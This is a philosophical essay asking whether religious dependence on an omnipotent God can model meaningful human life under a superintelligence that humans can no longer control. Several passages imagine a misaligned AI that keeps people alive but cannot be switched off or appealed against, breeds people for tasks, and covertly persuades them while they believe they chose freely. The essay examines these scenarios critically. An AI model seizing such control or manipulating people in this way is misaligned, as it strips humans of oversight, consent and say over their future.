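# Religious dependence on an all-powerful being as a model for meaning under superintelligence

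## What religious dependence is, and why it is compared with life under a superintelligence

Religious dependence means owing one's existence, circumstances and future to a divine power one cannot control. Judaism, Christianity and Islam each teach some version of it, and many of their followers consider it part of what makes their lives meaningful.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human abilities in practically every field, including strategy and persuasion. If people built one and lost control of it, they would be in a position similar to that of religious believers, living under a power they could neither resist nor check. Religious people seem to live with this, so perhaps others could too. No AI system was superintelligent in October 2026, but several of the companies that build the most capable models, including Meta and Google DeepMind, had by then written the risk of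 losing human control into their safety policies, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026).

### Life in AI custody

AI custody is the imagined condition in which a superintelligence keeps humans alive and provides for them, while they have no power over it or over their collective future. In an ordinary town under AI custody, food arrives, the clinic cures most illnesses and the houses stay warm. People marry, quarrel, keep gardens and teach their children to read, and they may even elect a mayor. But nobody can switch the AI off, change its goals, appeal against its decisions or move beyond its reach. It alone decides whether the population grows and whether the town will still be there in fifty years. The AI has never harmed anyone, and that record is the only evidence the residents have of how it will treat them in the future.

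The case deserves discussion because misalignment would not necessarily cause human extinction. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what is good for people, whether or not it is hostile to them. It might be indifferent to human welfare but have no reason to kill anyone. Feeding a few billion people might take very little of its resources. It might keep them alive to study them, or because its training left it with a weak preference for their survival, though not for their freedom. These are conjectures about a machine nobody has built, and they don't show how likely it would be to spare people.

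How much control the townspeople would have lost depends on how control is defined. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They add that a person can lose control at one level and keep it at another. A resident who decides to learn the cello, and learns it, has control over that part of life. A resident who wants to eat tomorrow exercises no control in getting the meal, because the AI has already made it a foregone conclusion. The residents have no control over the future of the species.

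The same paper reports three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI could disempower people: domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over humans; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. AI custody fully meets the definition of disenfranchisement. It is arguably incapacitation too, because the residents have good things without having the power to get them. Whether it is domination depends on the definition. Political philosophers often use the word more widely, to mean being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot check. In that sense, the AI dominates the town even if it never interferes.

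### Meaning, and what it is not

Even if the residents were perfectly content, their lives might not have meaning. Meaning in life is what makes a life significant or worthy of esteem, which is different from how pleasant the life is or whether it feels meaningful. Metz (2019), in *God, Soul and the Meaning of Life*, reports that most English-speaking philosophers now treat meaning as a value in its own right, which lives can have to different degrees. They associate it with several properties: the life makes sense or forms a story, merits admiration, contains something higher than animal pleasure, achieves a purpose, or contributes to something beyond itself. Few of them think that any one of these properties captures the whole idea.

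Happiness and meaning can each exist without the other. A scientist who toils to make a discovery about the universe may be miserable and still live a significant life. A very large majority in the field hold that someone who spends the rest of his days alone in a pleasant virtual reality gains no meaning from it. Some sceptics reply that talk of meaning is only a roundabout way of talking about well-being. Metz suggests in response that a person can apparently gain meaning by sacrificing her own net well-being for a cause, which would be odd if meaning and well-being were the same thing.

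Felt meaning is the sense that one's life matters, and it can be mistaken. A man who devotes thirty years to a charity that secretly embezzles every donation may feel that his life has been deeply worthwhile, but many would say it had less meaning than he felt. The distinction matters for evidence from believers, because surveys and testimony record how meaningful their lives feel to them.

Philosophers distinguish the meaning *in* a particular person's life from the meaning *of* human life as a whole, which is roughly whether the species exists for a purpose. Metz observes that neither logically implies the other. Humanity might have a purpose to which some individuals contribute nothing, and individuals might live admirably in a species that exists for no reason. AI custody affects the two differently, because it takes the collective future out of human hands but leaves people many of the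 activities that philosophers usually cite as sources of meaning in a life, such as love, inquiry and art.

### The God on whom believers depend

Classical theism holds that one God created the world and keeps it in existence. This God is a perfect being, a spiritual person beyond space and time who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Other religions recognise other powers, such as ancestors in traditional African religion and Brahman in Hinduism, but the argument about AI relies on the God of the Abrahamic faiths because that God's power is unlimited.

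The German Protestant theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher (1768–1834) understood God's omnipotence as more than the strength to win any contest. According to *Schleiermacher on Evil* (Adams, 1996), he held that the entire system of nature, in all times and places, rests on divine causality, and that everything God has the power to cause actually happens. Such a God has no rivals to overcome, since any rival would owe its existence and strength to him. A superintelligence could win contests, outplanning and outmanoeuvring every human institution, but it would still be a thing inside the universe, made by people and running on electricity.

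### Schleiermacher's feeling and Hegel's dog

Schleiermacher also gave the best-known account of religion as dependence. Enlightenment critics had judged religious belief by the standards of natural science and found it wanting. According to *Hegel's Criticism of Schleiermacher and the Question of the Origin of Faith* (Stewart, 2018), Schleiermacher responded by basing religion on something science could not challenge. In *The Christian Faith*, which he published in 1821–22 and expanded in 1830–31, he argued that piety is a feeling, not a form of knowledge or conduct. Section 4 of the expanded edition describes this feeling as being "conscious of ourselves as absolutely dependent", which he equates with being in relation with God. By "feeling" he meant an immediate awareness of oneself that comes before any concept or theory and is therefore steadier than a mood.

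Schleiermacher started from the claim that self-awareness always has an active side, because a person does things, and a receptive side, because things happen to her. The active side gives rise to a feeling of freedom and the receptive side to a feeling of dependence. The two always mix in our dealings with the world, because we are part of it, affect it and are affected by it. In his condensation of the text in *Reader's Guide to Schleiermacher's Christian Faith*, Cross therefore describes both our freedom towards the world and our dependence on it as relative. A farmer, for example, depends on the rain but can dig a ditch. Absolute freedom is impossible, because nobody can act without already existing, and nobody supplied her own existence. But we are absolutely dependent, because even our free activity, the part of us that feels most our own, comes from a source outside us. Schleiermacher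 called this source the "Whence" of our existence and took that to be the original meaning of the word "God".

Such dependence is therefore compatible with freedom. In *Schleiermacher, Realism, and Epistemic Modesty*, Mariña cites Schleiermacher's remark that the feeling of absolute dependence could not arise without some feeling of freedom. His believer acts, chooses and gets things done, and finds that she received her capacity to do so. Becoming weaker would not make her more dependent on God, whereas the townspeople in AI custody depend on the machine to the extent that they have lost power to it. Their dependence also could not be absolute in his sense, because an AI that feeds and watches people also responds to them, so they have some influence on it. On his account, the machine would itself be absolutely dependent on God, along with the rest of the world.

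Scholars dispute whether anyone has the feeling. Adams (2005), in *Faith and religious knowledge*, describes looking for it by searching yourself for a sense that you did not make yourself as you are, in your whole condition and even in your spontaneity. He reports that neither he nor his students could easily be sure they had it. Mariña thinks introspection is the wrong test. On her reading, Schleiermacher worked out what must be true for self-consciousness to be possible, and absolute dependence was one of the conditions. If she is right, the dependence is real whether or not a given person can detect it. She concedes that inferring God from this dependence remains problematic, because a much thinner notion, such as Being, would serve equally well in the argument.

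In an 1822 foreword to a book by his former student Hermann Hinrichs, Schleiermacher's philosophical opponent G. W. F. Hegel wrote that if religion rests on a feeling of dependence, then "a dog would be the best Christian", since a dog lives mainly in that feeling. He added that a dog even experiences a kind of deliverance when a bone satisfies its hunger. According to the online commentary *Karl Rosenkranz's 'Life of Hegel' 15/24*, people did not forgive him for this sarcasm.

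Stewart connects the joke with Hegel's view of human nature. Only humans have religion, so in Hegel's view it must draw on something only humans have, namely reason. Hegel wanted a faith with definite content, which a person could examine, find true and freely accept, whereas a feeling with no content leaves each person to fill it in as he pleases.

Hegel's retort is weak as a reading of Schleiermacher. In the expanded edition, Schleiermacher distinguished three stages of consciousness and placed the feeling of absolute dependence in the highest. As Cross reports, this feeling cannot arise at the animal stage, because a creature there does not yet distinguish itself from the world and so cannot notice that its whole existence comes from elsewhere. A dog's dependence on its master for dinner is only relative. But Hegel was replying to the first edition, and his example still counts against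 the looser idea, which many people hold, that relying on a greater power is ennobling in itself. If it were, a well-kept pet would be a model of the good life. Critics of AI custody could make much the same argument about the people living under it.

### Three kinds of dependence

The dog and the believer differ partly because "dependence" covers several relations. You can depend on another being for your existence, or for provision, where it supplies what you need to live. You can also depend on its discretion, where what happens to you depends on what it chooses and you have no way to make it choose one thing over another.

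In ordinary life, a person can rely on someone for support without being subject to their discretion, or the reverse. A pensioner relies on the state for her income, but if the law fixes the amount and a court will enforce it, no official has discretion over it. A smallholder under an absolute monarch may grow all his own food, but the monarch could take his farm tomorrow. According to classical theism, the pensioner, the smallholder and the monarch all depend on God for their existence.

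God stands in all three relations to creatures, keeping them in existence, providing for them and deciding what becomes of them, although many believers would add that God's goodness and promises leave little room for whim. AI custody combines provision with discretion. It involves dependence for existence only in a weak sense, since the residents might die if the AI stopped the food deliveries or decided to kill them. The AI did not create humanity, and if it vanished overnight the residents would still exist, hungry but free, whereas in classical theism nothing would exist if God stopped sustaining the world.

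### The argument from analogy

The case for taking religious dependence as a model can now be set out in steps.

1. Believers who depend totally on an omnipotent will live meaningful lives.
2. Certain features of that dependence explain why their lives are meaningful.
3. AI custody would share those features.
4. So human life in AI custody could be meaningful.

The conclusion is only about what is possible, so someone could accept it and still think custody would be a catastrophe worth doing almost anything to avoid.

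Premise 1 could mean either that God exists and believers really depend on him, or only that they believe this. Metz separates the two and considers only what difference God's existence would make, not what faith or belonging to a congregation might contribute whether or not God exists. An atheist can accept premise 1 only in the second sense. She would then have to attribute the meaning in religious lives to conviction, practice and fellowship, and ask whether people in the AI's custody could have these, and whether they could have them without deceiving themselves about the AI.

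The argument depends mostly on premise 2, because believers might find meaning in something other than their dependence. They love their families, study and make music, as unbelievers do. If those activities account for the meaning in their lives, dependence does not explain it, and the example supports only the weaker claim that total dependence does not by itself rule out meaning. That would still answer anyone who thinks powerlessness always makes a meaningful life impossible. But it would offer no guidance on how to live in custody, and custody might destroy meaning in some way that dependence on God does not.

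Premise 3 requires an AI to resemble God only in the features that explain why religious dependence can give life meaning. If the premise fails, life in an AI's custody could still be meaningful, since people might find meaning on grounds unrelated to religion. Six features are the main candidates for explaining the meaning found in religious dependence.

- The power's goodness. Believers trust that God wills their good, whereas a misaligned AI has other goals by definition.
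- A purpose worth sharing. According to purpose theory, a life is meaningful in so far as it fulfils a purpose that God has assigned to it. An AI might have no purpose for people, or one that they could not respect.
- Consent and exit. Some religious people choose their obedience and can leave it, which sets them apart from the residents of the town.
- Room for human agency. If God can cause what people do without displacing them as its authors, total dependence may leave their actions fully their own. An AI that arranged the same actions might not.
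- Self-restraint. A power that could settle everything may leave some things for others to settle, and its reasons for holding back may matter as much as the space it leaves.
- Worthiness of reverence. Believers hold that God deserves worship, apart from any advantage in offering it. A few people have already founded churches devoted to AI, but great power may be grounds only for caution.

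## Meaning from fulfilling a purpose set by God

Purpose theory, the most influential religious account of what makes a life meaningful, holds that a life gains meaning by fulfilling a purpose set by God. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, points out that receiving the purpose is not enough. If God meant someone to care for the sick and she never does, the assignment adds no meaning to her life. Most adherents also think she must take up the purpose freely.

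The theory is a claim about value and leaves open whether God exists. An atheist could accept it, though she would then have to conclude that every life is meaningless. The theory also doesn't require an afterlife or the belief that God's commands create morality.

Believers disagree about what God's purpose for people is. Christians often say it is to love God and one's neighbour, and Muslims often say it is to glorify God. According to one strain of Judaism, some of God's commandments apply only to the Jewish people. Metz thinks the theory could be true even if nobody knew what God wanted. He compares it with utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results, which philosophers take seriously even though the results are very hard to predict.

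### Whether God is necessary for meaning or adds to it

Supernaturalists think God or a soul is central to meaning in life. Some hold that no life could have any meaning without God or a soul, a view Metz calls extreme supernaturalism and attributes to Tolstoy and Kierkegaard, among others. Moderate supernaturalists hold that people's lives could have some meaning in a purely physical world, but that only God or a soul could give them a great or ultimate meaning.

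Many religious philosophers have moved to the weaker claim because the stronger one is hard to believe when applied to particular people. T. J. Mawson, for example, points out that the stronger claim would make the lives of Gandhi and the local wastrel equally meaningless in a godless universe. Philip Quinn, who also defends a religious view, thinks it beyond reasonable doubt that some meaning is possible without God.

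William Lane Craig, an American Christian philosopher, has defended the stronger claim. The main argument for it, as Metz reports it, starts from the idea that meaning is an objective value, higher than pleasure or getting what one wants. Such a value needs a source outside the sensations and desires that humans share with other animals. Only a perfect being could be that source, and God's purposes for people express his perfect nature. People who fulfil those purposes therefore become as godlike as humans can, by being generous, knowledgeable and creative. Craig applies the same reasoning to wrongdoing. In his view, God has reason to forbid rape because it is wrong, and it is wrong because it conflicts with God's nature. On this view, if God did not exist, there would be no difference between a meaningful life and a meaningless one.

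Critics accept that meaning is a higher value than pleasure but deny that it has to come from God. Metz compares meaning to health, which seems to be good for its own sake. It would be foolish to give up one's sanity for the pleasures of mania, yet biologists and psychologists can determine what makes a person healthy without referring to God. If one objective good can exist in nature, meaning might be another. The argument for the stronger claim therefore depends on where objective value in general comes from, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s without reaching agreement.

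Craig also argues that without God humanity is an accident of matter and chance, with no more purpose than a species of insect. Brooke Alan Trisel replies that nobody deciding whether Einstein's life was meaningful would ask whether anyone had intended him to exist. Metz observes that if humanity needed only a well-meaning creator, benevolent aliens much weaker than God could have filled the role.

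### Baier and the man in livery

The best-known objection to purpose theory comes from a lecture that the atheist philosopher Kurt Baier gave in Canberra in 1957. He imagined a guest at a garden party asking a man in a servant's uniform, "What is your purpose?" Baier considered the question insulting because it treats the man as a gadget, a domestic animal or perhaps a slave. It implies that other people set his goals and that his own wishes count for little. Baier thought that a God who gave people purposes would degrade them in the same way.

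Metz reconstructs the objection using Immanuel Kant's principle that one must respect other people's capacity to make their own decisions.

1. It is wrong to treat a person merely as a means, that is, as nothing more than a tool for someone else's ends.
2. To assign a person a purpose is to treat her merely as a means.
3. God is morally perfect and cannot do wrong.
4. So God could not assign anyone a purpose.

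If the argument is sound, purpose theory makes meaning depend on an act that God, by definition, would never perform. Baier's objection would still apply if the purpose were good for the person given it, since he objects to the degradation rather than to any harm. Some philosophers go further and hold that God's existence would make our lives less meaningful.

One could reject premise 1 in God's case by arguing that a creator may do as he likes with what he has made. Metz (2013), in *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, reports that some Muslims argue this way, treating people as something like God's property. He doubts that the argument suits Islam, which also teaches that humans have a special dignity and that God rewards and punishes them as they deserve. Metz instead grants that God must respect people and argues against premise 2.

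Metz argues that God could want people to do something, and could even have made them for it, without treating them merely as a means. He would have to ask them and leave them able to refuse. Similarly, a customer who pays for a haircut treats the barber as a means, but she would treat him *merely* as a means if she forced him to cut her hair at gunpoint.

### Requests, offers and threats

Whether Metz's reply works depends on what makes a request genuine. Polite wording isn't enough, since a robber can say "please". The threat of hell is the obvious difficulty, and Metz answers it by comparing God to a state that punishes criminals because they deserve it. The state's laws threaten people, but the threat is a side effect of just punishment, so it need not be disrespectful. Metz doesn't think this can justify eternal damnation, because no finite crime could deserve an infinite penalty. So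 a purpose theorist who wants to answer Baier probably has to give up the idea that God sends people to hell forever.

Rewards raise a similar problem. Offering a starving woman food in exchange for sex or a kidney is exploitation. Offering heaven in exchange for obedience might look much the same, since nobody could sensibly refuse. Metz replies that offering the woman food for part-time work in a soup kitchen would be less clearly exploitative, and that God's offer would resemble this one if he wanted people to act morally in return. The task is better, but the woman is still starving and no freer to refuse. Anyone who thinks respect requires a real chance to say no will find this part of the reply weak.

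Telling someone why she exists could be patronising, even without threats or bribes. Metz imagines God explaining that he would like people to be moral, but has to ask because their moral choices are valuable only if they make them freely. Similarly, a father might tell his adult daughter that he raised her in the hope of adding one more good person to the world, and that he hopes she will share this aim. She would have little reason to feel insulted, but she might well object if he had raised her because the family wanted a musician, even if he had never pushed her to practise.

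Metz's examples are most convincing when the purpose is to be a good person, because everyone already has reason to be one. Asking people to be good is asking them to adopt an aim they could endorse for themselves, which is very different from treating them as servants.

The appeal to free choice also explains why an omnipotent being would ask for help. Critics have argued that if God's plan requires human cooperation, then God needs us and is not all-powerful. Metz replies that omnipotence, as many theologians hold, does not include the power to do what is logically impossible. God cannot make someone freely choose to do right, because the choice would not then be free. If he wants a world that contains such choices, people can contribute something he could not produce himself.

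### Salles's dilemma

Sagid Salles revived Baier's objection in 2010, arguing that God would be unfair if he gave everyone the same purpose and would restrict their freedom if he gave them different ones. If everyone's purpose were to be morally good, some people would find it much easier than others because of their genes, upbringing and circumstances, so God would have given them unequal chances of a meaningful life. God could equalize those chances by suiting the purpose to the person, but then someone whose purpose was to be a human rights lawyer could not find as much meaning in being a pianist or a schoolteacher.

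Metz gives three answers. God could give everyone the same purpose and make meaning depend on how far each person gets relative to her potential. A woman who made 90 per cent of the progress open to her would then have a meaningful life, and one who made 35 per cent would not, whatever head start either had. God could also offer each person several purposes. Someone with the talents for human rights law would also be suited to philosophy, labour organising or coaching a debating team, and respecting her choice can't require God to offer an infinite list of purposes.

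His third, tentative answer develops an idea from Jacob Affolter, who thinks meaning would probably come from a unique purpose that God has for each person. If God made someone to be a human rights lawyer, that purpose might be part of who she is. Anyone with a different purpose would be someone else, so the lawyer could not complain that God had denied her another one. This argument seems to excuse too much. An owner who bred servants could tell each servant that he would have been a different person if he were free, and most people would still think the owner had wronged them. Metz would say that the servants' complaint is about what their purpose is, not about having been assigned one. But if so, the argument about identity cannot show that any particular purpose is acceptable.

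### Food for space travellers

Baier objected to assigned purposes in general. Another objection concerns what the purpose is. It uses an example that Metz credits to the American philosophers Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick, in which humans exist to be food for intergalactic travellers.

Suppose we discovered that this was true. We would exist because someone made us for a purpose, we would fulfil that purpose when the travellers arrived, and our lives would be part of a scheme much larger than the Earth. Yet hardly anyone would think that being eaten had made a life significant, and a person who hid from the travellers and spent his years studying birds would seem to have done better. So a purpose can be real and fulfilled yet worth nothing to the people who have it.

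The example suggests that a purpose's worth depends on what fulfilling it involves. Giving money to the poor seems worthwhile whether God assigned it or a neighbour suggested it, and being eaten seems a worthless purpose no matter who planned it. If that is right, a purpose's worth does not depend on whether it came from God.

Purpose theorists usually reply that God could not have assigned such a purpose, because a perfectly good God's purposes for people must have positive value. Metz points out that this shows only that God's purposes would be good. To show that we need God, the theorist must add that nothing would be worth doing unless God's nature made it so, which is Craig's claim again. Either way, the reply relies on God's goodness. Being eaten by the space travellers would be no more meaningful if their suppliers had unlimited power and had created humanity from nothing.

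### Whether a timeless God could have purposes

Metz rejects Baier's objection but raises his own against the stronger claim that without God there would be no meaning at all. Anyone who believes this has to explain what God has that nature could never supply. God might make our existence necessary rather than accidental, but so would an everlasting universe whose laws guaranteed that we would appear and in which we lived indefinitely. God might give us a part in a vast plan, but a civilisation with fast enough spaceships could do that too. God's goodness, knowledge and power don't obviously set him apart either, since humans have some of each.

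The properties that no creature could have are more abstract. According to much traditional theology, God exists outside time, never changes, and has no parts or limits. Metz argues that these are the best candidates for what makes God uniquely valuable, because a being with them would depend on nothing and could never fall apart.

But such a being does not seem able to have purposes. Adopting a goal, creating a world and responding to what people do all appear to take time and involve change. God would also presumably have one purpose for bees and another for humans, which is hard to reconcile with his having no parts. And a being with one purpose rather than another seems limited by it. So a timeless God could be the only source of meaning but could not give us purposes, while a God who exists in time could give us purposes but would not be special enough to be the only source of meaning.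 Metz offers this as a challenge, not a proof, and suggests that religious thinkers could locate meaning in worshipping God or in union with him after death rather than in fulfilling his purpose.

Affolter argues that God could assign many specific purposes without having multiple purposes in himself. Poettcker (2015), in *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life*, gives a fuller defence. He suggests that God never *adopted* a plan, because the plan has always existed in his mind. God also created time, so there was never a time when he had not yet decided. God's lack of parts is not an obstacle either, because a single act can have many effects, as when one signature starts a war. To be unlimited may mean only that nothing outside God constrains him. If it meant that no description could apply to God, as Metz's argument implies, then he could not be described as timeless or unchanging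 either.

Poettcker also denies that God needs all four of the abstract properties. Humans may have some goodness and knowledge, but God has them essentially, which could be enough to make him unique. On Poettcker's version of purpose theory, a life is objectively meaningful if and only if God intentionally created it and gave it the purpose of living in a loving relationship with him, and the one living it freely fulfils that purpose. This God is perfectly good, all-knowing, all-powerful and made up of more than one person, by which Poettcker has the Christian Trinity in mind. Since the Father, Son and Holy Spirit have always loved one another, God did not need to create anyone to have purposes or relationships.

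These replies make it plausible that God could have purposes, but they do less to show that meaning requires him. Poettcker argues that objective value needs a giver, and that humans are too changeable to be one. He illustrates this with aliens who arrive after humanity has died out and find banks full of cash, which is worthless to them. But money has value only because people agree that it does, so the example doesn't show that love or knowledge also needs someone to give it value.

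### Purposes set by a superintelligence

A superintelligence could have purposes, including purposes for people, since it would exist in time, change and have parts. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has described a superintelligence called Gabbo, an enormous engineered brain that is more persuasive than any human and has more military power than all the world's states combined. People can help Gabbo or resist her, but resistance only delays her plans. People take on alignment with her will as a purpose, and this tends to work out well for them. They respect it as they respect professional or religious ethics, and experience something like meaning or worship.

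The story makes it easy to believe that people under a superintelligence would *feel* that they had a purpose. Taylor assumes, without arguing for it, that their lives would really be meaningful, so that she can ask what would follow for people who live before Gabbo exists and can help or prevent her creation. In the story, Gabbo also has some use for humans, which Taylor concedes is easier to imagine if Gabbo is less powerful.

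A misaligned AI would use people for its own ends, if it used them at all. It might need their labour until it had enough robots, or keep them to study how intelligent species behave. It might also invent tasks to keep them occupied, an idea Nick Bostrom has considered for a world where machines do all the necessary work. Research is the closest parallel to the purpose of the God who wants free moral choices, because people would supply something the AI could not easily make. But the AI would value their choices as data, so cruel choices might be as useful to it as kind ones.

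Such an AI would also find it hard to make a request in Metz's sense. It would control the food supply, so even a polite suggestion would come from the power that decides whether people eat. It could promise to feed everyone regardless, but they couldn't hold it to that promise. It might not need threats, either. In Metz's example, God has to ask because he cannot make people choose freely, whereas a very persuasive superintelligence could get the answer it wanted and leave people believing they had decided for themselves.

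The AI did not create the people already in its custody, so it could not truthfully tell them that its purpose was the reason they existed. If it bred later generations to do particular jobs, it could truthfully tell them so, and they would be in the position of Baier's man in livery.

Taylor is more hopeful about what a superintelligence would want. She thinks it could pursue forms of value that humans are not intelligent enough to imagine, and she offers a simple model in which superintelligences tend to agree. Each one's values are a vector of length 1, drawn at random from the same distribution, and the state of the universe is a vector of length at most 1. The value an AI places on a state is the dot product of the two vectors, so an AI with values *U* brings about the state *U*. A second AI with independently drawn values *V* gives that state a score of *U·V*, and the average score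 is

E[*U·V*] = Σ E[*Uᵢ*] E[*Vᵢ*] = ‖E[*U*]‖².

This cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the values in the distribution average exactly zero. On average, a superintelligence would therefore be at least as pleased with a universe that another one had optimised as with one that none had. But the judge in this calculation is another superintelligence, not a human. The model also sets the value of a universe without superintelligence at zero, however well people in it live, so it doesn't show whether those people would have reason to share the AI's goals.

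An AI might still assign something worthwhile, such as teaching children to read. The assignment could be useful, because the AI might know which children needed help and who would teach them best, but the teaching would be worthwhile even if no one had assigned it. An assignment from God could add more, because believers can trust that a perfectly good being's purpose is worth fulfilling even when they can't see why. People have no such reason to trust a purpose they don't understand from a misaligned AI, because its intelligence makes it better at achieving its goals but doesn't make those goals good. If a teacher learned that the AI had set up her school only to study how children acquire language, she would have no reason to value her part in the experiment, though she would still have taught her pupils to read.

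## Vows of obedience and the experience of giving up one's own will

A believer who thinks God has given her a purpose usually still decides for herself how to pursue it. Monks, nuns and other members of religious orders who vow obedience hand much of that decision to someone else. Benedict of Nursia (480–547) wrote his Rule, which many Western monasteries still follow, for anyone "ready to give up your own will, once and for all" (translation printed in Macmillan's *The Development of Monasticism*). He promised that the labour of obedience would bring them back to God.

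A monk offers his will to God but takes orders from an abbot, who is human and can be wrong. Christian writers on obedience therefore had to work out what abbots may demand and what protects a monk from a bad abbot.

### Obedience in the Rule of Benedict

Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *Obedience*, a translation of the fifth chapter of the Rule of Saint Benedict, describes monks who drop what they are doing as soon as a superior gives an order. They live by another person's judgement and want an abbot over them. A monk who does the task while grumbling in his heart gets no reward, because God sees the grumbling.

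Chapter 7 of Benedict's Rule sets out twelve steps of humility. At the second step, according to *The Twelve Steps to Humility* (2012), a monk stops loving his own will and taking pleasure in satisfying his desires. At the third, he submits to his superior for the love of God, in imitation of Christ, who obeyed even to death. Benedict expected the effort to ease with time. In the chapter's closing lines, quoted in Christianity Today's *Benedict's 12 Step Guide to Humility*, a monk who has climbed all the steps does out of love and habit what he once did out of fear of hell.

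Benedict made it hard to take the vow on impulse. Chapter 58 of his Rule, in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *The Instruction for Receiving Brothers*, requires a newcomer to keep knocking for four or five days and put up with rough treatment before he is let in. He then lives as a novice, supervised by a senior monk who tells him about all the hardships of the life. The monks read him the whole Rule after two months, again six months later, and once more four months after that. At the first reading they tell him that he may enter if he can keep the Rule and is free to leave if he cannot. If he stays, he writes out his promise, lays it on the altar and gives away all his property. From that day the Rule forbids him to leave, and he no longer has power even over his own body.

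The monastery keeps the clothes a monk arrived in, so that it can send him off in them if he ever leaves. Under chapter 29 of Benedict of Nursia's *La règle de Saint Benoît*, a monk who has left can return up to three times, in the lowest place.

The abbot makes the final decision on everything, but he has to listen first. In chapter 3 of his Rule (Saint Meinrad Archabbey, *Calling the Brothers for Counsel*), Benedict tells the abbot to assemble the whole community for any important matter, because God often shows the better course to the younger monks. The abbot hears everyone's advice, thinks it over alone and decides without a vote.

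Under chapter 64 of the Rule of Saint Benedict, in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *The Appointment of the Abbot*, the abbot is chosen by the whole community or by whichever part of it has the sounder judgement. If the monks conspire to elect someone who will tolerate their vices, the bishop, neighbouring abbots or local Christians should step in and appoint someone better. The abbot must keep the Rule himself and try to be loved rather than feared. He should correct people gently, so that he doesn't break the pot by scraping too hard at the rust. According to chapter 2, in eCatholic2000's *Holy Rule Of Saint Benedict*, he stands in the place of Christ and so may command nothing contrary to God's law. The same chapter, in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *The Qualities Required of the Abbot*, warns him that he will have to account for every soul in his care on the Day of Judgement.

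When a superior orders a monk to do something he cannot do, the monk should accept the order gently, according to Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *If Things Impossible Are Assigned to a Brother* (chapter 68). If the burden is far beyond his strength, he may explain why, patiently and at a suitable moment. If the superior still insists, the monk must accept that the task will do him good, and obey out of love, trusting in God's help.

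### Ignatius of Loyola and the surrender of judgement

The Jesuits, founded by Ignatius of Loyola (c. 1491–1556), took obedience further. In the early 1550s their Portuguese province split between supporters and opponents of its former head, and about thirty men left. Ignatius wrote to the province in March 1553 that other orders might outdo the Jesuits in fasting and night vigils, but he wanted his own men to distinguish themselves by obedience (*Ignatius on Obedience*).

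Ignatius of Loyola divided obedience into three degrees. In the lowest, a man only carries out the order, which Ignatius thought hardly counted as obedience. In the next, he makes the superior's will his own, so that he wants to do what he is told. In the highest, he also gives up his own judgement and agrees with the superior that the order is right.

Ignatius conceded that the mind cannot help accepting what seems plainly true, so a Jesuit could bend his judgement only where the evidence left room for doubt. He gave several reasons for asking even that much. He thought that a man who obeys an order he considers foolish has to force himself, and sooner or later loses his cheerfulness and then his perseverance. Judgement can also go wrong just as the will can, he reasoned, so anyone who follows the superior's will to avoid mistakes should follow the superior's judgement too. He also argued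 that a society stays united only if its members think alike, and that a man who keeps back his judgement has not offered his whole self to God.

Ignatius accepted that superiors make mistakes. He told Jesuits to obey a superior because the superior holds Christ's place, whether or not he is wise or good, and assured them that God would make up for the superior's shortcomings. Without that assurance, Ignatius's arguments give a Jesuit reasons to want to agree with his superior, but little reason to think the superior is right.

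Ignatius suggested that a Jesuit learn obedience by seeing Christ in his superior, looking for reasons in favour of an order instead of reasons against it, and then acting without further inquiry. His examples included Abba John, an early monk who watered a dry stick for a year because someone had told him to. A Jesuit did not have to obey an order that was manifestly sinful. If he disagreed with an order, he could pray about it and put his view to the superior, as long as he was ready to be happier with whatever the superior decided. Superiors had their own superiors, up to the general, who answered to the pope. Ignatius believed that a man who obeyed in this way kept his freedom, and that he perfected the free will God had given him by returning it to God.

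The order's Constitutions use a harsher image, in which a Jesuit should let his superior direct him as if he were a dead body, which anyone can carry anywhere, or an old man's staff. According to Nies (2023), in *Obedience in the Church and in the Society of Jesus*, Ignatius's secretary, Juan Alfonso de Polanco, had already used the image of the dead body in a 1551 letter, and it goes back to the Franciscans. Nies, himself a Jesuit, explains that the order was growing fast across the world and needed the doctrine to make quick decisions and end disputes. Later manuals left out this context. In his view, the 1553 letter, which Jesuits heard at meals once a month for generations, encouraged them to treat the act of obeying as meaningful in itself.

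### Al-Ghazali on trust in God

The Muslim theologian Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (1058–1111) used the image of the corpse more than four centuries before Polanco, but his corpse is in God's hands, not a human superior's. He was describing *tawakkul*, or trust in God, which he explained through the *wakil*, the advocate to whom a person hands over a legal case. In *Faith in Divine Unity and Trust in Divine Providence*, he held that a falsely accused man can be confident in an advocate who is rightly guided, able, eloquent and "utterly compassionate".

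Al-Ghazali describes three degrees of trust in God. At the lowest, a believer relies on God as a client relies on an advocate, after considering whether he is fit for the job. At the second, the believer is like an infant who knows nobody but its mother, clutches her clothes and cries for her when frightened. At the highest, the believer is like a corpse in front of the person who washes it, as an older translation, *Revival of Religious Learnings*, puts it. Al-Ghazali also gives a gentler comparison for this degree, with a child who knows that its mother will come looking whether or not it cries. Someone in this state may even stop asking God for things. He considered the state possible but rare, and hard to sustain.

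On his account, a person's trust can fail because she doubts one of the advocate's four qualities, or because her heart stays anxious even though she is sure of them. Abraham, for example, believed that God could raise the dead but still asked to see it done.

Al-Ghazali wanted believers to keep working while they trusted in God, rather than behave like corpses. He wrote that only fools think trust means lying on the ground like a plank, and that someone who wants a crop has to plough. He told of an ascetic who went into the mountains and vowed to ask nobody for food until God supplied it. After seven days the man was close to death, and God told him that he would get nothing until he went back to live among people, because God preferred to feed his servants through one another's hands. Abu Bakr kept selling cloth in the market after he became the first caliph, until the community gave him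 an allowance.

The believer's response to the result changes. If a thief steals her savings, she stays calm because she believes that whatever God has destined for her is better. This belief has to cover even death by hunger, which al-Ghazali says she should expect to be good for her in the next life.

According to *Ibn Arabi on the Circle of Trusteeship* (Khalil, 2023), the mystic Ibn Arabi (d. 1240) described a circle in which a person entrusts her affairs to God, and God in turn entrusts her with acting as his deputy.

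### What monks and nuns say about obedience

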